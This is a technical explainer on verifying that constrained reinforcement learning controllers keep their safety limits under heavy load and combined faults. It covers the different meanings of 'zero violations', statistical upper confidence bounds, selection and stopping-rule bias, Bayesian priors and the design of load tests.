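# Verifying that a learned controller keeps its safety limits under heavy load and rare combined disruptions

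## Constrained controllers, load levels and disruptions

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to perform a task well while keeping certain measured quantities within stated limits. On a power grid, the controller might set the output of generators and batteries, and the limits would be the ratings of the lines. On a walking robot, it might set joint positions, with limits on body tilt or contact force. Engineers usually train such controllers in simulation, where most episodes resemble ordinary service. Limits are harder to keep when demand is heavy or two faults coincide, and verification has to check whether the controller also keeps them under those conditions. Researchers usually describe success as "zero constraint violations", but they use the phrase for quite different properties, so it has to be defined first.

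In reinforcement learning, a controller, also called a policy or an agent, receives the state of the system at each time step, picks an action and then receives a numerical reward, which is higher when the task is going well. One complete run, from a starting state to an end time or an early termination, is an episode. The training algorithm runs many episodes and adjusts the controller's parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. This procedure does not include safety limits. A designer can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, but must choose its size. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a humanoid robot learning to squat. A well-chosen penalty did about as well as their constrained method, but the right size depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear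 way to choose it beforehand.

### The constrained decision process

Constrained methods keep the limit apart from the reward. Their standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write it as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward $r$, a cost $c \ge 0$, a distribution of starting states, a maximum episode length $H$ and a cost limit $d$. The cost registers trouble. Commonly it is 1 on a step where the monitored quantity is past its limit and 0 on every other step, so that an episode's total cost is the number of steps in violation. Write $R(\tau)$ for the rewards of an episode $\tau$ added up over all its steps, and $C(\tau)$ for its costs added up in the same way. The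 training problem is then to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le d .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy, the starting states and chance can produce. So $d$ limits the average cost per episode, and a single episode can exceed it. Because costs are never negative, the constraint rules out violations only when $d$ is zero, and researchers seldom set it to zero.

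Tetteh and Fleming illustrate the gap with 100 episodes, of which 90 have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. The average is 10, well inside a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. They then measured the same gap in trained controllers on a simulated navigation task from Safety-Gymnasium, a common benchmark, running each controller for 100 test episodes with a new layout every time. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) had an average cost of 19 over three training runs, which meets the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also did very little of the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three other algorithms. All four of the other algorithms tested on this task had average costs between 47 and 55, so they exceeded even the average limit they were trained to meet.

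For some quantities, it is right to limit the average or total. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use before it reaches a charger must stay below what its battery holds. High energy use on an early hill does no harm if the rest of the route is flat. Contact force, however, must stay within its limit at every moment, because gripping later parts gently does not repair one the robot has already crushed. Researchers do not always make this distinction carefully. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, describe the constrained decision process as requiring safe outcomes "at all times", which the formula above does not require.

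### Limits on the average, on the episode and on every step

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven ways of writing the constraint. Besides the average, two of them matter most for verification. A limit at every step has the form

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi\,\big] = 1 \quad \text{for every step } t,$$

where $c$ is now the monitored quantity itself, such as a temperature, and $\xi$ is its limit. A limit on the probability of any violation in an episode has the form

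$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for at least one } t\,\big] \le \delta ,$$

where $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the set of states past the limit and $\delta$ is a small tolerated probability, say 5%.

The table below applies all three to sets of 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each, where cost is the number of steps in violation. It treats the 100 episodes in each set as if they were everything that could happen.

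| Costs of the 100 episodes | Average at most 25 | Violation in at most 5% of episodes | No violation at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 at 0, 10 at 100 | passes (10) | fails (10%) | fails |
| 100 at 1 | passes (1) | fails (100%) | fails |
| 97 at 0, 3 at 1,000 | fails (30) | passes (3%) | fails |
| 100 at 0 | passes | passes | passes |

A controller that breaks its limit in every episode can therefore have an excellent average, as long as each breach is short. The controller in the third row rarely breaks its limit, but when it does, the breach lasts the whole episode.

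There is a bridge between the two weaker limits, and it runs one way. Wachi and colleagues derive the inequality

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{any violation}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of steps in violation}].$$

An episode with a violation counts once on the left and at least once on the right, so holding the average number of violating steps per episode below $\delta$ guarantees the episode limit. Mestres and colleagues use a version of this argument. The condition is strict, because the average share of unsafe steps in an episode of $T+1$ steps can be no greater than $\delta/(T+1)$. Their humanoid episodes last ten seconds at 50 decisions a second, or 500 steps, so allowing a 1% probability of a violation per episode would mean an average of at most one unsafe step in 50,000. Keeping the system safe 99% of the time is a far weaker condition, which *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning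 via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) describes as necessary but not sufficient for safety over a whole episode.

Mestres and colleagues also found that training directly on the episode limit tended to stall, possibly because the signal is sparse. They trained on a smoothed cumulative cost instead, then reported the share of episodes with at least one violation. This is sensible, but the training constraint therefore differed from the quantity in the safety claim, and readers of such results have to check which of the two a figure measures.

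### How training enforces a limit

The commonest technique is an adaptive penalty, or Lagrangian method. With $J_R$ for the average reward total and $J_C$ for the average cost total, the algorithm seeks a policy that maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

and raises the weight $\lambda$ while the estimated average cost exceeds $d$, lowering it again when there is room to spare. Tetteh and Fleming point out the weakness: two policies with equal average cost produce the same adjustment, however different their worst episodes are. With neural networks the method does not guarantee even the average.

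CPO instead restricts each policy update. The new policy must stay close to the last one, so that estimates from recent episodes remain roughly valid, and its estimated cost must remain within the budget. Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical guarantee of safety, during or after training, for CPO or the popular Lagrangian algorithms.

Some training schemes penalise violations at individual steps. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a spacecraft controller to grip tumbling objects, a violation cuts off the controller's future reward with a probability proportional to its severity. A hard impact is therefore penalised at the step where it happens, and good behaviour elsewhere in the episode cannot offset the penalty. This is closer to what an engineer wants from a force limit, but it is still an incentive, and the controller can finish training having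 only partly learned to avoid violations.

The result also varies with the training seed, the random starting point of a training run. Tetteh and Fleming used one algorithm with five seeds to train five controllers to move a simulated two-legged walker within a speed limit. The worst tenth of episodes averaged below the budget of 25 for four controllers and 28.3 for the fifth. Anyone making a safety claim therefore has to specify whether it applies to one controller or to the training procedure.

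### Three meanings of "zero violations"

"Zero constraint violation" can mean that no violation occurs during training. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) use the phrase in this sense in the full title of *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that, with high probability, every policy executed during learning keeps its *expected* cost within the threshold, though individual episodes can still exceed it. Their "stepwise" variant limits the expected cost at a given step, which is also an average. The proof requires knowing in advance a policy that is strictly within the limits, as well as that policy's costs. When the learner has neither, the guarantee weakens to a constant total amount of violation.

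The total constraint violation over a training run is also ambiguous. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes "soft" violation, which lets episodes below the threshold cancel episodes above it, from "hard" violation, which adds up only the excesses. Soft violation can be zero while hard violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and neither total implies that each episode was safe.

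In *Learn With Imagination*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) set the stronger goal of never breaking the limit during training. They put a safety filter between the learning controller and a simulated mobile robot. The filter replaces each proposed action judged unsafe with the nearest safe one. The algorithm also penalizes the controller with an "imaginary cost" for what its own action would have led to, so that the controller can learn to do without the filter.

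The phrase can also refer to test results. On a simulated running task, Tetteh and Fleming report zero cost for one algorithm over 300 test episodes, 100 for each of three training seeds. All the episodes drew their starting conditions from one simulator. The algorithm could still have a small probability of violation, whose upper confidence bound depends on the number of episodes, and the result gives no information about faults that the simulator never introduced.

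The third use is mathematical and means that no violation is possible under stated assumptions. The guarantee that Sun and colleagues rely on for their filter requires a model that matches the robot exactly, bounded accelerations and turning rates that the controls can always realise, and a time step that shrinks towards zero. It also requires that at most one obstacle be safety-critical at any moment, which excludes the case where two hazards close in together. Once they remove the filter, they claim only zero violation "in expectation" for the converged controller, and they leave part of the formal argument to future work.

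Experiments may also fail to meet a theorem's conditions. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that theirs do not satisfy their own requirements on the number of training episodes per update or on the size of the updates. The violation rates they measured are still evidence about the controllers they tested, but the theorem does not guarantee those results.

### A store with one disruption, and with two

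A small example makes the role of combined faults concrete. Take a tank, or any other store, whose level $x$ must stay between 0 and 10. At each step something pushes the level by an amount $w$, and the controller applies a correction $u$ of at most 1.0 in either direction:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + w_t - u_t, \qquad |u_t| \le 1.0 .$$

Real controllers must also keep quantities such as inventory and battery charge within bounds. *SafeOR-Gym*, by Ramanujam and colleagues, includes problems of this kind and records violations as costs. In its battery problem, the simulator clips an out-of-range charge level back into the allowed interval and adds a penalty based on how far out of range it was. A real tank that overflows is not corrected this way.

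A disruption is an event outside the controller's choice that makes the limits harder to keep. Suppose a blocked outlet pushes the level up by 0.6 a step. The controller can cancel this and has 0.4 of correction left over. If it does nothing, a level that starts at 5 passes the upper limit on the ninth step, so an episode with one blocked outlet tests what the controller has learned.

Now block two outlets at once. The push is 1.2, and full correction still leaves a rise of 0.2 a step. The safety margin, meaning the distance from the level to the limit, starts at 5, and

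$$\frac{10-5}{1.2-1.0} = 25 .$$

Even with the strongest correction, the level reaches 10 after 25 steps and passes it on the next. A weaker correction makes this happen sooner. The controller could have gained more time only by keeping the level lower before the outlets failed. If it had been holding the store at 1 when they failed, it would have had 45 steps. The length of the test also matters, because an episode that ends after 20 steps finishes with the level at 9 and counts as a success.

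A combined disruption is two or more disruptions in the same episode, whether they overlap or follow one another. In the store, only overlapping faults are impossible to correct. If the first outlet clears before the second blocks, the push never exceeds 0.6.

The load level is the demand placed on the system as a share of its normal or rated demand. For the store, let it be the inflow, with 100% the amount that the open outlets exactly carry away, and let each 10 percentage points above that push the level up by 0.1 a step. If normal service runs between 80% and 120%, then 150% is a stress load, one chosen above the range expected in service. Load and disruptions draw on the same 1.0 of correction:

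| Load level | Blocked outlets | Push per step | Rise after full correction | Steps from 5 to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.6 | none | never |
| 150% | 0 | 0.5 | none | never |
| 150% | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 100% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 150% | 2 | 1.7 | 0.7 | just over 7 |

A controller could pass a stress-load test and a single-fault test without difficulty and still have no way of surviving the two together.

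Which constraints such a case violates depends on how rarely it occurs. Suppose that two outlets block at the start of one episode in a hundred, that each episode has 100 steps and starts at level 5, and that the controller makes no mistakes. The level is past the limit for 75 steps in the episode with the blockage and never in the other 99. The average cost of 0.75 meets a budget of 1, and the violation rate of 1% meets a tolerance of 5%, so the only constraint violated is the one that applies the limit at every step.

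The operating domain is the stated range of conditions for which someone makes a safety claim. For the store, it might be a load between 80% and 120%, at most one blocked outlet at a time and a starting level between 2 and 8. The largest push in that domain is 0.8, so an adequate correction always exists, but testing or proof is still needed to establish that the trained controller applies it. If the domain is widened to include two simultaneous blockages of unlimited duration, the claim becomes false for every controller, because the outlets are then too small and further training cannot change that.

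## What a count of zero violations shows

The most direct way to check a controller is to run many test episodes inside its operating domain and count those that contain a violation. Let $p$ be the unknown probability that a randomly drawn episode contains a violation. If the episodes are independent, the probability of seeing no violations in $N$ episodes is $(1-p)^N$. A controller that violates its limit in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without a violation, so a count of zero in 100 episodes is only weak evidence against a 1% rate. It is stronger evidence against a 3% rate, which would produce that count only about 5% of the time.

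### From a clean run to an upper confidence bound

The upper confidence bound makes this reasoning exact. It is the largest violation probability still compatible with the test results at a chosen confidence. The tester first picks $\delta$, the accepted risk of ending up with a bound that is too low; a $\delta$ of 0.05 means 95% confidence. (In the constraint formulas above, $\delta$ was the tolerated probability of a violation. From here on, that tolerance is $p^*$.) The bound $p_U$ is the rate at which a clean run would have probability exactly $\delta$:

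$$(1-p_U)^N = \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_U = 1-\delta^{1/N}.$$

For large $N$, $\delta^{1/N}$ is close to $1 + (\ln \delta)/N$. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, the bound at 95% confidence is close to $3/N$.

| Clean episodes | Bound at 90% confidence | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4.99% | 6.4% |
| 59 | 3.8% | 4.95% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 0.30% |
| 5,000 | 0.046% | 0.060% |
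| 3,000,000 | 0.8 in a million | 1 in a million |

The bound is therefore 3% for each of the three controllers behind Tetteh and Fleming's zero-violation result. Running all 300 episodes on a single controller would have lowered it to 1%.

When violations do occur, the Clopper–Pearson bound generalises the formula. With $k$ violations in $N$ episodes, it is the rate $p_U$ at which a result that good or better would have probability $\delta$:

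$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j}\, p_U^{\,j}\,(1-p_U)^{N-j} = \delta .$$

Setting $k=0$ gives back the first formula. For other values of $k$, statistical software computes the upper bound as a quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $N-k$.

The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure. Whatever the true violation rate is, at most 5% of test campaigns will produce an upper bound below it. This is not the same as a 95% probability that a particular controller's rate is below its bound, and the difference matters once someone has chosen that controller from a larger set.

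Demonstrating a lower violation rate requires more episodes without a violation. Showing at 95% confidence that violations occur in fewer than one episode in a million takes about 3 million such episodes. At ten seconds each, one robot would have to run continuously for 347 days. A simulator can reach this number by running thousands of copies at once, but any error in the simulator is present in all 3 million episodes. Directed simulation methods can estimate such low rates from fewer episodes, under further assumptions.

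### A lunar robot and a satellite servicer

Two simulation studies from 2026 recorded zero violations over enough trials to give useful bounds. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained one controller to walk a four-legged robot over simulated lunar ground and move its arm to a commanded position. They set three hard constraints: nothing but the feet may touch anything, the body may not roll or pitch past 90°, and the feet may not strike the ground too hard. They then ran 5,000 simulated robots for one ten-second episode each and recorded no breaches. Every episode ran to its full length even if the robot got into trouble, so early endings cannot have hidden a breach. At 95% confidence, the probability of a breach in an episode is at most 0.0006, or about one in 1,700.

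All 5,000 episodes took place on easy rough terrain, so the bound applies only to that kind of ground. The researchers chose it because this experiment was meant to measure constraint satisfaction, and they studied robustness to terrain separately. On the steepest craters, with slopes near 30°, the arm's average position error was 13 cm, compared with about 3 cm on easy terrain. The count of zero provides no evidence about how often the robot would fall on those slopes, though falls are probably more likely there.

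The robot also had soft constraints, and training discouraged violations of these less strongly than violations of the hard constraints. The figures below are the percentage of episode time the robot spent past each limit. The second column is for a controller trained with only the hard constraints.

| Soft limit | Easy rough ground | Same, trained without soft limits | Easy hills | Average hills | Hard hills |
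|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body speed | 11.58 | 22.66 | 11.66 | 13.79 | 15.14 |
| Joint deviation from normal posture | 6.45 | 38.60 | 5.22 | 5.95 | 8.16 |
| Foot slip | 2.52 | 4.27 | 2.55 | 2.89 | 3.50 |
| Knee torque | 0.006 | 13.92 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| Hip torque | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Joint speed | 0 | 4.89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stumbling | 0 | 3.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Constrained training clearly changed the robot's behaviour, and the gain shrank only slowly as the hills got steeper. The speed limit is a special case because a robot that never exceeded 0.25 m/s could not have reached the farthest targets, 2.5 m away, within the ten-second episode. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also point out that the time a robot spends past a limit does not show how far past it the robot went.

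In the second study, *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, one trained controller flies a two-armed spacecraft to a tumbling object, grips it and stops its rotation. The object never struck the body of the spacecraft in 1,000 random trials, which gives an upper bound on the collision rate of 0.003, or about one trial in 330.

The controller did exceed other limits. It passed the contact-force limit in 0.27% of control steps, the thruster limit in 0.12% and the joint-torque limit in 0.02%. The target was turning faster than allowed in 3.55% of steps, mostly because that limit takes effect at first contact, when the controller has only begun to slow the tumble.

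These step percentages can make violations look rarer than they are. A trial lasts 30 seconds at 50 decisions a second, or 1,500 steps, so 0.27% of steps is an average of four steps per trial over the force limit. Those steps could be concentrated in a handful of trials or spread across nearly all of them. The peak force on each gripper averaged 14.6 N in successful trials, with a standard deviation of 4.3 N, against a limit of 20 N. If the peaks are roughly normally distributed, about one in ten exceeds the limit. On that rough estimate, the share of trials with a force violation is about 40 times the share of steps.

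### CORE-RL

An episode can also be free of violations because it ended early. A robot that falls over at once never breaks its speed limit. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, built a test procedure around this problem. They had in mind a buyer, such as a telecoms operator, that receives a controller from a vendor and can query it but not look inside. Their procedure counts an episode $\tau$ as a failure when

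$$\text{the task goal is not met} \quad \text{or} \quad C(\tau) > d,$$

where $C(\tau)$ is the episode's total cost and $d$ is a budget that the buyer sets. The controller passes if the Clopper–Pearson bound on its failure probability, at 90% confidence, is no higher than $p^* = 5\%$.

GS and colleagues applied the procedure to three Safety-Gymnasium tasks: a four-legged "ant" with a speed limit, and a car and a point robot that must reach goals while avoiding hazards. On each task they trained one controller with each of four algorithms. Two of these, PPO and TRPO, are standard methods that ignore the constraint, and the other two add a Lagrangian penalty to them. Each controller then ran 10,000 test episodes without added noise, with $d$ set to 100. All six controllers trained without a constraint failed the test, with failure rates between 10.6% and 99.9%. The six constrained ones did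 as follows:

| Task and algorithm | Goal missed | Over budget | Either | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO-Lagrangian | 1.58% | 79.72% | 80.93% | 81.82% | fail |
| Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81% | 0 | 0.81% | 1.04% | pass |
| Car, PPO-Lagrangian | 10.10% | 3.74% | 13.69% | 14.49% | fail |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | fail |
| Point, PPO-Lagrangian | 5.80% | 2.02% | 7.75% | 8.38% | fail |
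| Point, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | pass |

The fifth row shows why the combined definition is useful. That controller would have passed on cost alone, but it missed the goal in nearly 6% of episodes.

The zero in the second row means that none of the 10,000 episodes had a cost above 100. The controller's average cost was still about 30 per episode, so it regularly exceeded its speed limit. The budget of 100 was four times the limit of 25 that the algorithms had used in training. To check how much the budget mattered, GS and colleagues averaged this controller's bounds over nine settings with small bounded noise. The average was 3% with a budget of 100 and 80% with a budget of 25.

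To map an operating domain, they added noise to the controller's observations and actions, each at 0%, 5% or 10% of the variable's range, and ran 10,000 episodes at each of the nine combinations. Any of the nine resulting bounds could be wrong, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. Each bound gets a $\delta$ of 0.1/9, or about 0.011, and the chance that any of the nine is too low is then at most 10%. The settings that pass make up the certified domain.

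For the better point-robot controller, that domain is narrow. With normally distributed noise on its actions only, its failure rate stayed near 3%. The rate rose to 39% with 5% noise on its observations and to 67% with 10%. The ant controller that had passed without noise did better, though its disturbances were smaller, bounded at 6% of range. It passed in seven of nine settings and failed in the two that combined the strongest action disturbance with a disturbed observation.

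The car results show how easily a controller near the 5% limit can switch between passing and failing. The TRPO-Lagrangian controller failed without noise (bound 5.10%) and passed with 5% and 10% noise on its actions (4.93% and 4.84%). The noise probably did not make it safer. With 10,000 episodes, an observed rate near 4.5% varies by about 0.2 percentage points between batches by chance, which is enough to move the bound across 5%. The same controller narrowly failed in all nine combinations of altered mass and friction, with bounds between 5.1% and 5.8%, and GS and colleagues judged it unreliable when its actions arrived late. Strictly, the mass and friction results apply only to the nine combinations tested, and extending them to settings in between requires assuming that the failure rate changes smoothly.

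Ten thousand episodes is far more than a good controller needs to pass. With no failures, 45 episodes are enough to certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, because the upper bound is $1 - 0.1^{1/45} = 0.0499$. The requirement rises to 77 episodes with one failure, 105 with two, 306 with ten and 2,275 with a hundred. It grows so quickly because the observed failure rate approaches the tolerance (4.4% in the last case), and distinguishing a rate just below 5% from one just above it takes a lot of data. On the nine-point grid, the correction raises the minimum from 45 failure-free episodes per point to 88, or 792 in all.

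### When the bound does not hold

The formulas require independent episodes. GS and colleagues drew a new starting state and new noise for each episode and fully reset the simulator between episodes. This requirement is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose someone tests the store from the previous section in 1,000 episodes but takes every inflow pattern from 20 recorded days. If the pattern determines whether the level crosses its limit, the test has produced only 20 independent results, and the bound is 14% instead of 0.3%. The problem is worse on real equipment, since weather and wear carry over from one episode to the next.

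A bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 4,950 of 5,000 clean episodes were easy and 50 were hard, the pooled bound is 0.06%, but the bound for the hard condition alone is 5.8%. A controller that fails in 2% of hard episodes would still have a 36% chance of passing all 50. Clean episodes at rated load likewise provide no evidence about a stress load.

In the satellite study, the researchers ran 1,000 ordinary trials and four more batches of 1,000 in which the object tumbled faster than in training. They recorded no collisions in any of them, although the share of successful captures fell from 99.5% to 79.8% in the fastest batch. Pooling all 5,000 trials gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the collision rate. For a mission that will meet only the fastest targets, only the 1,000 trials in the fastest batch are relevant, so the bound is 0.3%.

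Counting steps instead of episodes is the error that makes a controller look safest. The lunar robot's 5,000 episodes contain 2.5 million control steps, so $3/N$ gives about one violation in 800,000 steps. But consecutive steps are strongly dependent, because a robot that is stable now will almost certainly be stable a fiftieth of a second later. The figure is also a rate per step, and each episode has 500 steps. Multiplying the two gives 0.0006 per episode, the same rate that counting episodes gives, so the larger count adds no information.

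A claim about the training method has to be tested across training runs rather than episodes. A company that retrains its controller for each site needs to know how often training produces a bad one, and a million episodes of one controller provide only one observation of that. If the controllers from five training seeds all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of training runs is $1 - 0.05^{1/5}$, or 45%. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues report 12 hours of training on one graphics card, so 59 runs on that card would take about a month. GS and colleagues used one seed for each combination of task and algorithm, so their results rank twelve particular controllers but provide little evidence about which algorithm is safer.

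### Choosing a controller after the test

Developers seldom test just one controller. Suppose that they have ten, each with a true failure rate of exactly 5%, and accept any that completes 45 episodes without a failure. Each has a probability of $0.95^{45}$, or 9.9%, of passing. The probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.099)^{10} \approx 0.65 .$$

Two times out of three, the developers will have a controller with a certificate that its rate is below 5% at 90% confidence, even though none of the ten has a rate that low. Each test was valid on its own, but the error is to report the winner's test as if it had been the only one. The developers can either test the winner again on new episodes and report only the second result, or apply the Bonferroni correction across the candidates, which raises the requirement from 45 clean episodes to 90. The correction in CORE-RL covers the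 nine noise settings of one controller but not the choice among several controllers, so a buyer who picks the best of four vendors has to correct for that choice separately.

Stopping rules cause the same bias. GS and colleagues suggest that testers save effort by extending a test only while certification still looks feasible. This is reasonable for deciding when to give up, but not for deciding when to declare success. Suppose a controller has a true failure rate of 5%, and a tester checks it after 45 episodes, again after 77 if there has been a failure, and again after 105, accepting it the first time it passes. The chance of a wrong acceptance is 9.9% at the first check, 14.5% by the second and 17.6% by the third. Repairing each failure and rerunning the same test causes a similar problem, and the repair may also be fitted to those particular episodes.

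### Using earlier evidence

Assessors usually have some evidence about a controller before they test it, such as the service record of earlier versions or a proof that covers part of its behaviour. Ignoring this evidence seems wasteful, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to use it. The assessor states a prior, meaning a probability for each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, 44 clean episodes give a 90% probability that the rate is below 5%, which is almost the number of episodes the classical method requires. A more favourable prior reduces the number further.

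Software engineers worked through this argument in the 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that testing could not establish the failure rates required of life-critical systems. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years of testing on a single system. The same year, Littlewood and Strigini took a Bayesian approach in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that an assessor who starts from near ignorance and sees a system run for some period without failure should give only about even odds that it will run for the same period again. With the uniform prior above, the probability that $N$ clean episodes will be followed by $N$ more is $(N+1)/(2N+1)$, which is just over one half for the lunar robot's 5,000 episodes.

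A strong prior changes these odds, but then the conclusion rests on the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, a later development in the same field, makes the dependence visible. The assessor commits to only one or two statements and assumes the worst about everything else. Say that the assessor gives probability $\theta$ to the controller being free of failures throughout its operating domain. In the worst case, the remaining probability sits just above the tolerance $p^*$, where a bad controller is hardest to detect. After $N$ clean episodes,

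$$\mathbb{P}[\,p \le p^*\,] \;\ge\; \frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p^*)^N} .$$

| Prior probability $\theta$ of no failures | Clean episodes for 90% probability that $p \le 5\%$ | Clean episodes for 95% probability that $p \le$ one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86 | 5.1 million |
| 0.5 | 43 | 2.9 million |
| 0.8 | 16 | 1.6 million |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.75 million |

An assessor who is already 90% sure needs no tests for the first claim, and a sceptical one needs nearly twice the classical number. For the second claim, even a prior of 90% reduces the number of tests by only three quarters. Justifying $\theta$ is the hard part. A record of earlier versions supports it only as far as the new controller resembles them, and retraining a neural network from another seed can change its behaviour in ways a developer cannot easily inspect.

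### Certificates on training data and bounds on average cost

A sound statistical guarantee can also cover the training data rather than the controller. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) studies training from logged episodes, where the learner has no simulator to practise in. The method scores each logged episode for safety, keeps those above a threshold and trains a controller to imitate them. To set the threshold, it draws 200 episodes at random and checks whether each exceeded its cost budget. If the results are good enough, the method certifies that at most 25% of the kept episodes are over budget. Otherwise, it issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection. The chance of issuing a false certificate is at most 10%.

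Haroon and Fleming stress that the certificate is a statement about the training set. On a simulated swimming task, the method did not issue a certificate. The selection it fell back on was only 14.5% over budget, well within the target, but the controller trained on it had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. A controller trained only on swimming episodes within budget still averaged 37. Small imitation errors can take a controller into states that the logged episodes never visited. On a task with a running car, by contrast, more than half the logged episodes were over budget, yet a controller trained on all of them had an average cost below 1 against a budget of 10.

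Their validation also illustrates the selection problem. They repeated the certification 6,000 times per task, drawing 200 fresh labels each time. False certificates stayed below 10% of all attempts on every task, as the theorem requires. But on the ant task the method issued only 25 certificates, all of them false, and on one navigation task it issued 283, also all false. On another navigation task it issued 3,891, of which only 7% were false. Likewise, when nearly all the controllers being tested are bad, most of those that pass do so by luck.

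Haroon and Fleming ran the controllers themselves and computed bounds from the results. The Clopper–Pearson bound on the probability of an over-budget episode was 22.4% for their controllers and 62.7% for controllers trained on all the data. Both figures pool fifteen tasks, so neither describes any single task. They also bounded the average cost, which the usual training constraint limits. The measured average was within budget on twelve of the fifteen tasks, but the bound confirmed this on every seed for only ten.

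Bounding the average cost takes more episodes than bounding the violation probability, because a rare episode can have a very high cost. After 100 clean episodes, the violation probability may still be as high as 3%. If a bad episode can have a cost of up to 1,000, the average cost may be as high as 30, which exceeds a budget of 25 even though the tester has seen no violations. Counting violations avoids this problem because each bad episode counts once, however severe it is.

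The results of GS and colleagues allow a direct comparison on the same data. For average cost they used Hoeffding's inequality, which adds to the measured average a margin of

$$\text{range of the cost} \times \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

For a cost with a range of 1,000, testing over 10,000 episodes with the corrected $\delta$ gives a margin of 15. The car controller's measured average cost of 29 therefore became a bound of 44, while the bound on its failure probability was only half a percentage point above the observed rate. Reducing the cost margin from 15 to 1 would take 225 times as many episodes, or 2.25 million at each noise setting.

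## Experiments at rising load levels

Running episodes without violations at normal load doesn't bound the violation rate at heavier loads, so a load test counts violations at several load levels. This produces a curve of violation rate against load, ideally with a second curve for the safety margin. An assessor can use these curves to see whether the controller stays within its safety limits up to the edge of the operating domain, and how much further the load can rise before it violates them.

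### Choosing the levels

The load levels should come from records of past demand, which give the range the system has had to serve, and from equipment ratings, which give the load at which even the best correction reaches its limit. The store's operating domain covers loads from 80% to 120%, which could be the range of recorded demand, with at most one blocked outlet. The largest push in that domain is 0.8, which leaves 0.2 of the correction. That is enough for another 20 percentage points of load, so the equipment can cope with up to 140%.

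Good test levels are 80%, 100%, 120%, 130%, 140% and 150%. The claim is most likely to fail at 120%, the highest load it covers. Results at 130% and 140% show how much margin the controller has above that load. At 150% every controller must eventually violate the limit, so a result with no violations would mean the test is faulty, most likely because the episodes end too soon.

In a voltage-control task, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scales demand between 0.7 and 1.3 times normal, and in a wider setting between 0.5 and 1.5. If test episodes are spread evenly over either range, half of them run below normal load. Light load can also be hard to handle, for example when solar panels push up the voltage on a street that is using little power, but few episodes run near the top of the range.

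A tester can also make demand swing harder without raising its average. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) multiplies normal load by a random factor $S$, and for its stress test replaces this factor with

$$S^{\text{stress}} = 1 + 1.4\,(S-1).$$

A factor of 1.10 becomes 1.14, and 0.90 becomes 0.86. This is a useful test of fast changes but gives little evidence about a load that stays high all day.

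Testers can search for the load at which a system fails. *RestoreBench* (2026), a benchmark on repairing failed power-flow calculations, raises demand in one part of a grid until the solver no longer finds a solution. It then narrows the interval between the last level at which the solver succeeded and the first at which it failed, down to 0.02 on its stress scale. Testers can use the same search to choose load levels around a controller's breaking point, but they need to run many episodes at each level, because the controller may violate its limit in some and not in others. The violation rate may also fall and rise again as load grows, so a search that narrows a single interval can miss an unsafe load level below it.

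### Fixed conditions, paired scenarios and pass criteria

Everything except the load should stay the same from level to level, including faults, sensor noise and the mix of loads. On a grid this is not entirely possible, because extra demand needs extra generation. *RestoreBench* shares the increase among the generators in proportion to their normal output, within their limits. Because it states this rule, readers can see what changed along with the load.

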